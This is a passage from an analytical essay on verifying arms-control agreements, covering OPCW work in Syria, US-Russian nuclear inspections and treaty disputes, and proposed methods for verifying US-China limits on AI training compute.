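Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered their report on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, and the investigation closed. The investigators had not visited the town, as Russia complained, and this was a real weakness in their evidence. But Russia had accepted the investigation two years earlier, before the investigators had blamed Syria for anything.

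In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia had no veto there. The new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on three towns, Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, in reports published between 2020 and 2023. In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation, a penalty no member had received before.

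The OPCW became better at investigating Syria between 2013 and 2021, and its members became more willing to impose a penalty. Neither change led Assad to reveal his hidden weapons. Syria's vote at the OPCW mattered little to him, and an honest declaration would have contradicted years of denials and helped anyone who wanted to prosecute his officials.

### Syria after Assad

Assad fled in December 2024 and the rebel leader Ahmad al-Sharaa took over, but Syria's obligations under the Convention stayed the same. The OPCW now had information that more than 100 sites, in addition to the 26 declared ones, might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. In January 2026, Syria's delegate told the Security Council that inspectors had made eight trips to 23 sites with unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

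The largest discovery came in May 2026. Inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared, Associated Press reported. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the material at Al Qutayfah, 37 kilometres north of Damascus. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the May find, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW had not verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons.

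Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told OPCW members that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, arranged interviews with witnesses and opened every previously closed site. That account comes from SANA, Syria's state news agency, but the discoveries support much of it.

The search is slow even with cooperation. If inspectors kept visiting 23 sites a year, they would need more than four years to see 100. Some of the sites are in dangerous areas, and the people who ran the programme have scattered. The new officials may not know what Assad's officers hid or where. Panama's delegate noted in January 2026 that inspectors were still waiting for important documents and for access to some sites. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered that October, welcomed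 the destruction of the 42 munitions but added that the OPCW and Syria still had to destroy the rest of the programme and identify those who had used it. The OPCW's shortage of money may slow the work further.

### Other reasons for Syria's cooperation

The obvious explanation is that the new government does not want the weapons, and there is some evidence for this from before it took office. Al-Saleh used to lead the White Helmets, volunteers who rescued people after air strikes. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes him recalling his years of attending OPCW conferences on the group's behalf to demand justice for victims. He was asking for the truth about the programme long before he could benefit as a minister from revealing it. Al-Sharaa's views are harder to establish, since he led an armed group and had no chemical weapons stockpile to give up.

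Syria also had money and recognition to gain. The day before the Council restored Syria's voting rights, the United States announced that it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. According to Arab News, Syrian officials now want a timetable for finishing inspections so that the OPCW will end its special measures against Syria.

The order of events suggests that sanctions relief was not the only motive. Al-Sharaa received the OPCW's Director-General in February 2025 and inspectors began visiting sites in March, but President Trump did not announce the lifting of American sanctions until May. The new government may have hoped for relief from the start, but Assad could have hoped for it too, and he offered much less. The same reward is more persuasive to a government that loses nothing by accepting it, and al-Sharaa's officials were exposing crimes committed by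 their enemies.

The new government's control of the archives and bases made the discoveries possible, but it does not explain why that government shared them, since Assad had controlled most of the same places and had better records. The end of most of the fighting is a stronger alternative explanation, because gunmen had attacked an OPCW convoy in 2014 and some sites were outside government territory. Inspectors would probably have reached more sites in peacetime even if Assad had stayed, but peace would not have made his government answer truthfully about buildings it had controlled all along.

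Israel's air strikes on suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell may also have mattered, because they left the new government with less to keep. Turkey and Pakistan told the Security Council that further strikes were hindering the inspectors.

These explanations are hard to separate because Syria changed its leaders, its enemies and its prospects within a few days. The case shows that the inspectors' legal powers were enough to uncover hidden weapons once the host government helped, but not how al-Sharaa's government would behave if inspectors accused it of a violation of its own.

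Russia's position changed less than Syria's. Its representative told the Security Council in January 2026 that the OPCW had fabricated evidence and relied on false witnesses, and dismissed talk of new samples and inspections as unrealistic. Russian support had helped Assad avoid the consequences of refusing to answer questions, but Russia's objections did not stop the inspections once Syria itself wanted them.

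### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is an older example of a government that wanted inspectors to believe it. It secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the programme and invited the IAEA to look into its past. Inspectors visited the former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and compared the production records with the remaining uranium. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any bombs.

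The IAEA was working under the same type of safeguards agreement that Iraq had evaded, and the Additional Protocol did not yet exist. De Klerk's government had already decided it was safer without the bomb, and it hoped to end South Africa's isolation. But it was not fully open, since it waited twenty months after joining the treaty to admit that the bombs had existed, and it had destroyed many of the weapons documents.

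### How American and Russian inspectors counted weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missiles in person for most of the period from 1988 to 2020. According to Podvig and Woolf, their negotiators wanted to detect any violation large enough to matter militarily, early enough to respond, and did not try to catch every breach.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and reported changes. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each country could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. Up to 30 inspectors could stay permanently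 outside one missile factory in each country.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) applied similar methods to long-range missiles and bombers from 1994 to 2009. American teams conducted more than 600 inspections under the treaty, and Russian teams more than 400. START also settled the old argument over missile telemetry by banning most encryption and requiring each side to hand over recordings.

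New START replaced it in 2011. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Each side had 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. An inspection of a missile base worked roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors flew in and named the base they wanted to see. The host had to stop moving missiles there.
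2. The host told them how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host opened its front section and put covers over the warheads to hide their design.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the declaration. They could use a radiation detector on any object that the host said was not nuclear.

If one missile in ten carried more warheads than the host had declared, ten random checks in a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and twenty checks over two years would have an 88% chance. If only one missile in 300 were overloaded, ten checks would have about a 3% chance of finding it. The method was therefore likely to expose a large violation but not a tiny one, as the negotiators intended.

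The two sides carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, for example when a missile moved between bases. They could check these notifications against satellite pictures and what inspectors saw later, so a false notification would have had to match both to go undetected.

### Three disputes between the same governments

Podvig and Woolf compare three disputes over compliance, which ended very differently.

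| Dispute | Military value of the weapon or radar | Did the two sides share the basic facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989 | Low | Yes | The Soviet Union admitted a violation and agreed to dismantle the radar |
| RS-24 missile, from 2007 | High | Yes | The treaty's joint commission agreed on a way to treat the missile as legal |
| 9M729 missile, 2013–2019 | Disputed | No | The United States left the INF Treaty |

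The Krasnoyarsk radar stood farther inside Soviet territory than the treaty allowed, but it could not have done much for a national missile defence. Washington pursued the complaint anyway, partly because doing so helped it defend American missile defence plans that were themselves incompatible with the treaty. Three members of the US Congress who visited the site in 1987 concluded that the radar's position and direction broke the rules, although most of them doubted that it could guide interceptors. American officials then reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START while the dispute continued. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted START, and in September 1989 he agreed to take the radar down.

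The RS-24 missile was potentially more serious. START barred either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, or from giving a nearly identical missile a new name to avoid the rule. Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and the only replacement in production carried one warhead. In 2007 Russia tested that missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. This eventually let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads on land-based missiles than it otherwise could have.

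The United States could have called this a violation but apparently decided not to. A new type was supposed to differ in ways that inspectors could recognise and that served some function. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the missile's container, though the box's only function was to make the missile easy to recognise.

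The RS-24 was a more serious breach than the radar but did not cause more trouble, so seriousness alone did not decide how governments responded. Podvig and Woolf argue that the parties' commitment to arms control mattered most. But START was due to expire in December 2009, only two years after the first RS-24 test, so the United States also had little time to gain from a complaint. The agreement over the red box is a doubtful success for verification, because both governments preserved good relations by agreeing not to apply a rule as its drafters had meant it.

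American officials believed that Russia had first tested the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to more than 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The INF Treaty permitted long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but it did not permit a country to put that missile on a truck afterwards. The dispute was therefore about whether both sets of tests used the same missile, and Russia apparently said they did not.

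The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged violation publicly in November 2018. It never released its evidence to Russia or the public, though it showed some to NATO allies. Russia denied the allegation and made its own complaints, including that the United States could fire cruise missiles from its missile defence launchers in Europe. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

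Inspections might have helped, but the treaty's right to inspect had expired in 2001, twelve years before the dispute. Podvig and Woolf also fault the vague definition of a cruise missile's range and the American habit of releasing details a little at a time. So in the INF dispute, unlike the other two, both the parties' aims and the means of checking were weaker.

In February 2007 President Putin complained in a speech in Munich that countries such as Iran, India and Pakistan had intermediate-range missiles while the INF Treaty barred Russia and the United States from having them. By 2018 American officials were making a similar complaint about China. The treaty had removed missiles that two rivals had aimed at each other in Europe. Thirty years later each government wanted such missiles, or at least the option of building them, because of countries that had never signed.

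### New START lost its inspections before its limits

New START broke down one part at a time, which makes it easier to see what each government still wanted.

| Period | Inspections | Exchange of data | Limit of 1,550 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Up to 18 a year by each side | Yes | In force from 2018, after seven years for reductions |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | None | Yes | In force |
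| February 2023 to February 2026 | None | Stopped by both sides during 2023 | In force, and both said they would respect it |
| Since 5 February 2026 | None | None | Expired |

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, but they never agreed on how to restart inspections. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it said that Western travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. That August it closed its bases to American inspectors.

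In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck the Engels bomber base two months earlier, and he accused the West of helping. His stated reason fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. The suspension may also have been meant to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and either motive would have led to the same decision.

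Putin promised at the same time to keep to the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors, but it kept to the limits. American officials thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit in 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. They could not be sure without inspections, because a country can load extra warheads onto existing missiles without changing anything a satellite would see.

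The INF Treaty and New START can also be compared over the years 2014 to 2019, when both were subject to the same poor relations between the United States and Russia. The two governments had imposed sanctions on each other over Ukraine, and Washington was accusing Moscow of breaking the INF Treaty and interfering in an American election. Yet they finished the reductions that New START required and kept inspecting each other's nuclear bases, so hostility alone cannot explain why the INF Treaty failed. Both governments still wanted a limit on long-range weapons but had begun to doubt the ban on shorter-range ones. New START also had working inspections, though, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the governments' aims.

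### No limits since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. On 5 February 2026 the treaty ended, and for the first time in more than half a century no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

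Reports soon appeared of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) describe in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal extension in this field, although he agreed that talks should start quickly. In late September he said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

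Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

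China has an obvious reason to refuse limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A shared ceiling of 600 would require the other two to give up almost 90% of their warheads, while a ceiling of 5,000 would let China expand its arsenal to about eight times its current size. An unequal limit is possible in principle. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China says the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

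The American position has changed more than the Russian one. When New START took effect, the United States could treat China's arsenal as a minor concern. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in February 2026 that China's arsenal had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and was on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030. A limit shared only with Russia would now constrain American forces while China's grew. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, described the end of New START as the end of American "unilateral restraint". It is unclear whether the United States now prefers no limit to one that excludes China, or is holding out for better terms.

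### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

The results in Shenzhen are consistent with the strategist Colin Gray's argument in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states. His successors still make this case. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) repeats Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least, and the foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) quotes another of his sayings: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?"

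Trachtenberg's argument starts from the claim that political conflict causes states to arm, rather than arms causing conflict. The worse the conflict, the more useful a state finds its weapons, so it will refuse any limit that would weaken it, or cheat if it signs. States on good terms could easily agree to limits but would gain nothing from them. The United States, for example, doesn't need an arms treaty with Britain or France. He believes meaningful agreements with Russia and China are impossible because they want to overturn the existing order and the United States wants to preserve it.

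Some of the history supports Gray, since the deep cuts of the INF Treaty and START came only after relations had begun to improve. The Reagan administration had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that one purpose of the proposal was to win support in Congress for new weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it, but Gorbachev accepted it six years later because the Soviet leadership by then wanted something different.

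The agreements of 1972 are a less clear case. The two sides were still adversaries when President Nixon signed them in Moscow, less than three weeks after he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But the limits required them to give up little. The Senate had nearly cut off money for missile defences before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union had already scaled down its own system. Dodge and Trachtenberg stress that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its offensive nuclear forces after signing. That counts against the American officials who had expected Soviet restraint, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith, since the agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

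Gray's argument fits the later years of New START less well. If hostile states refuse any limit that matters, it is hard to explain why the two governments completed their cuts in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, and let inspectors into nuclear bases until the pandemic. A supporter of Gray could answer that the limits did not matter much. This is a fair point about the United States, because the Obama administration concluded in 2013 that the country could safely reduce its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below the treaty's limit. But Russia was replacing old missiles throughout this period and might have deployed more warheads without a limit, though nobody can say how many.

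Gray's reasoning is weak where it assumes that rivals with opposed political goals must also disagree about every weapon. In a secret letter of January 1967, which Perkovich quotes, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more offensive weapons. He wrote that if he gave in, Moscow would feel compelled to do the same, and both would spend enormous sums without becoming safer. Rivals in this position need a limit because each would otherwise build these weapons, and they can agree on one.

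In reply to arguments like Gray's, Perkovich says that better relations and arms control strengthen each other. The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this view, because Gorbachev wanted a new treaty and so had a reason to correct an old violation. But relations were also improving for other reasons at the time, so the treaties cannot account for all of the improvement. Dodge may be right that negotiations cannot improve relations by themselves, even if they help governments that are already trying to improve them.

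Dodge and Trachtenberg also argue that America's adversaries cheat while the United States keeps its word. Perkovich accepts that Russia's record is poor, but notes that the United States has tended to leave agreements openly, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran. He suggests that both cheating and open withdrawal begin when military or technical change makes an old bargain worse for one side, which then looks for a way out. Governments without opposition parties or a free press may find cheating less risky than democracies do.

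Gray's claim, like the claim that successful treaties must have been shallow, is too easy to defend against contrary evidence. A fair test needs some independent measure of what each side would have built without the limit. The end of New START may supply one. If the American and Russian arsenals stay near 1,550 deployed warheads each for years without a treaty, the limit was probably restraining them little by the end. If both grow quickly, it was probably holding them back, although China's expansion would explain some of the American increase.

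## Verifying agreements between states on AI

When American and Russian aims changed, both countries already had inspectors who knew how to count warheads. By contrast, engineers have not yet built much of the equipment that verifying an AI treaty would require. It is also unclear whether the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, want any limit on it.

Developers train an AI model by processing data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips sit in data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, and anyone who copies the weights can run it. A treaty could restrict the chips, the training, the model's abilities or its use.

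### What a state could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China might verify a bilateral agreement if either country were willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

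| What to check | Possible with existing technology | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count chips, keep a register and install cameras | Chips that securely report their own location (at least two years) |
| Whether anyone is doing a large training run | Limits on data flow between small groups of chips | Re-running logged work in a data centre both sides trust; tamper-proof monitors beside the chips |
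| What a model can do | Basic secure tests, probably soon | Chips that can resist a government's attacks; better tests |
| How a state uses a finished model | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres |

Counting chips is the simplest of these jobs, but inspectors have to enter the facility to do it. Remote checks would use signal delay to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher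 and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using verification methods first to enforce American export controls, as practice for later agreements. That would test the technology, but it might also make China less willing to accept it, because its first use would be to enforce controls aimed partly at China.

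Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how they are being used. Chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, so a treaty could require them to be divided into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the limit would also hamper legitimate work such as generating video, and developers might find ways to train with less communication.

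A state could submit a weaker version of its model for testing than the one it uses. Even if it submits the right model, the tests may miss dangerous abilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the study, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### A limit on training, in numbers

Many proposals limit training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The total is

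number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the chips run at 40 percent of capacity for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁶ operations. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 300 days to do the same work, so the other parties would have that long to find it.

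Better algorithms shorten that time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Time for 10,000 hidden chips | Hidden chips needed to finish in 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 300 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | 3,300 |
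| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 33 days | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 |

From the first year on, the state could build the forbidden model without breaking a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the parties lowered the limit in response, the state would have to hide its work again, but it could do so in a much smaller building.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how much harder smaller data centres are to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test the paper cites, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this was a single open study and that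 intelligence agencies may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four include a ceiling on training computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the lowest ceiling in about three days and take eight years to reach the highest. A lower ceiling covers more of the dangerous work, but inspectors would have to watch far more sites.

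At declared sites, inspectors would check the operator's log of how its chips were used. The 100,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ in a tenth of a month, so the operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of that month's chip time. If a tenth of the log were false, inspectors who re-ran 30 equal pieces chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. But a state could spread the forbidden run over a year, so that it took up less than 1 percent of the log. Inspectors would then need to re-run about 380 pieces for a 95 percent chance of picking a false entry.

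### Proving compliance without revealing the model

To re-run logged work, inspectors need the code and the weights, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore sharper for AI than for nuclear fuel, which an inspector can weigh without learning how to build a bomb.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a way around this. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but any change to the file would produce a different string. The check would run roughly as follows:

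1. As the state's data centre works, hardware there produces commitments for the code, data and weights.
2. The state gives the commitments to the inspecting party, which learns nothing about the files from them.
3. The inspecting party later picks some of the work to check.
4. The state sends the original files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
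5. The neutral data centre runs an agreed test, such as repeating part of the computation, and reports only whether the work followed the rule.

The result is only as reliable as the hardware used in the first step. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments, but outsiders cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The alternative is to record all traffic on the data centre's network. The recording devices can be simpler than AI chips, so rivals could build them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install these devices within months, while new security features inside the chips would take years to spread. They also say the cost and difficulty of using the network method at scale are still unknown.

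*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to make the network method work without a processor that both sides trust. It does not cover undeclared chips. Commitments can expose a false log, but they reveal nothing about a building that inspectors don't know exists.

The tests could also cause disputes. An inspecting government wants to keep its tests secret so that the other side cannot prepare a model to pass them. The other side wants to read the tests first, in case one is designed to steal its secrets.

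### What could be ready, and for whom

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the technical problem hard. They assumed that states could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. Their conclusions vary a good deal by type of agreement.

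| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
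| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could verify today require little restraint. Downs and colleagues similarly complained that governments comply with shallow treaties because compliance is easy.

Both studies make more optimistic assumptions about politics than about technology. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues warn that without such will, most AI computation will stay unverifiable. Their findings therefore apply to governments that want a limit and fear that others will cheat, and are not evidence about a government in deadlock, which would have no reason to build the neutral data centre. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Scher co-wrote both.

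### Access and hidden clusters

A data centre is in some ways easier to open to inspectors than a missile base. A commercial one may be far from any military secrets, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep the two apart. But armies use the same chips as banks and hospitals, and nobody can tell from outside what a chip is computing. On the two measures that Vaynman and Volpe used, AI appears to belong with cyber weapons and biotechnology, on which states have reached almost no agreements.

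Inspectors could detect violations more precisely at declared AI sites than at declared nuclear sites, because computer logs can be nearly complete, while plutonium accounts always contain measurement errors. Undeclared sites are the weak point, as they were for the IAEA in Iraq. Once the operator has deleted the files, a training run leaves no trace comparable to the particles on a uranium plant's walls.

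Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced. That would be enough for a hundred clusters like the hidden one in the example, though there is no sign that anyone has gathered them. If a state actively concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

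American export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors might find harder to follow. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it developed its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

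### Judging a violation and responding in time

Compliance with a compute limit is easy to judge, because a training run either exceeded the limit or did not. But governments care about what a model can do, and compute is an increasingly poor guide to that. A limit on dangerous abilities would fit the treaty's purpose better, but governments would argue about test results, much as the United States and the Soviet Union argued about encrypted missile signals.

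Somebody would also have to lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. If every party had to agree to the change, one that had found a better algorithm could block it and legally exploit the old limit. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically each year, though nobody knows how quickly algorithms will improve.

The parties could also restrict research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance. It notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could monitor both. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors would need to rely less on monitoring people and more on monitoring chips.

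After a finding, the other parties would need time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, one six months behind the other. Their AI models stay frozen, but both countries keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, so after two years each has sixteen times as much. A country that secretly resumed work would therefore advance faster than it could have at the start.

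At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose progress is frozen. By month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example this happens in month 19. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. One proposal he discusses, from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

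These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan counts only the cost of monitoring, not the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production, which would slow Gan's clock.

In the model, if the country behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An unequal freeze would be safer for the leader, but the country behind might reject it, as Japan came to reject its smaller share of battleships.

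Even a prompt response could not undo some violations. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile, but they cannot easily confirm that it has deleted every copy of a file.

### Do nuclear and chemical precedents carry over?

People who favour the comparison point out that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and necessary for the forbidden product. Inspectors could use methods they already know, such as registers, cameras, random visits and checks on what leaves a factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument that the OPCW's controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons are a strong analogy for controls on chips. Harack and colleagues add that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options before the 1987 INF Treaty.

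Objections to the nuclear analogy concern what happens after the plutonium or compute has been counted. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as today, but a fixed amount of compute may by then produce a far more capable model. A thief can also make many copies of stolen model weights, which is impossible with a warhead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stresses that each analogy has significant limitations.

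The precedents seem most useful for locating chips and least useful for deciding whether a computation was dangerous. Hidden sites, refused access and protective allies defeated many earlier inspections, and better cryptography would not solve any of these problems.

### Proposals for an international agency

Researchers have proposed international AI organisations since at least 2023, when Ho and colleagues suggested bodies that could set safety standards and verify compliance, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes four models. The first would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The second would set standards and monitor compliance, like the IAEA, and is the only one that would verify anything. The third would help countries gain access to AI, as Gavi does with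 vaccines, and the fourth would run joint safety research, like the physics laboratory CERN.

An agency has some clear advantages. It could run the neutral data centre, which needs an operator, and offer advice that does not come from Washington or Beijing to states with few experts of their own. Its staff could also keep working when relations between the two governments were poor.

But an agency with a governing board would face the same disputes over seats, money and findings as the IAEA and the OPCW. An agreement between the United States and China might need only a joint commission like those of the Cold War, plus the shared data centre. A commission would be quicker to set up than an agency, but it would not cover chips in other countries.

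China and the United States also disagree about international AI rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In November 2026, President Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral arrangement therefore looks more likely for now than a global agency.

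### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, and the Chinese turned to American export controls on chips. The talks may have been deadlocked because China had no interest in limits while it was behind, or China may equally have been bargaining for chips in return for cooperation on safety.

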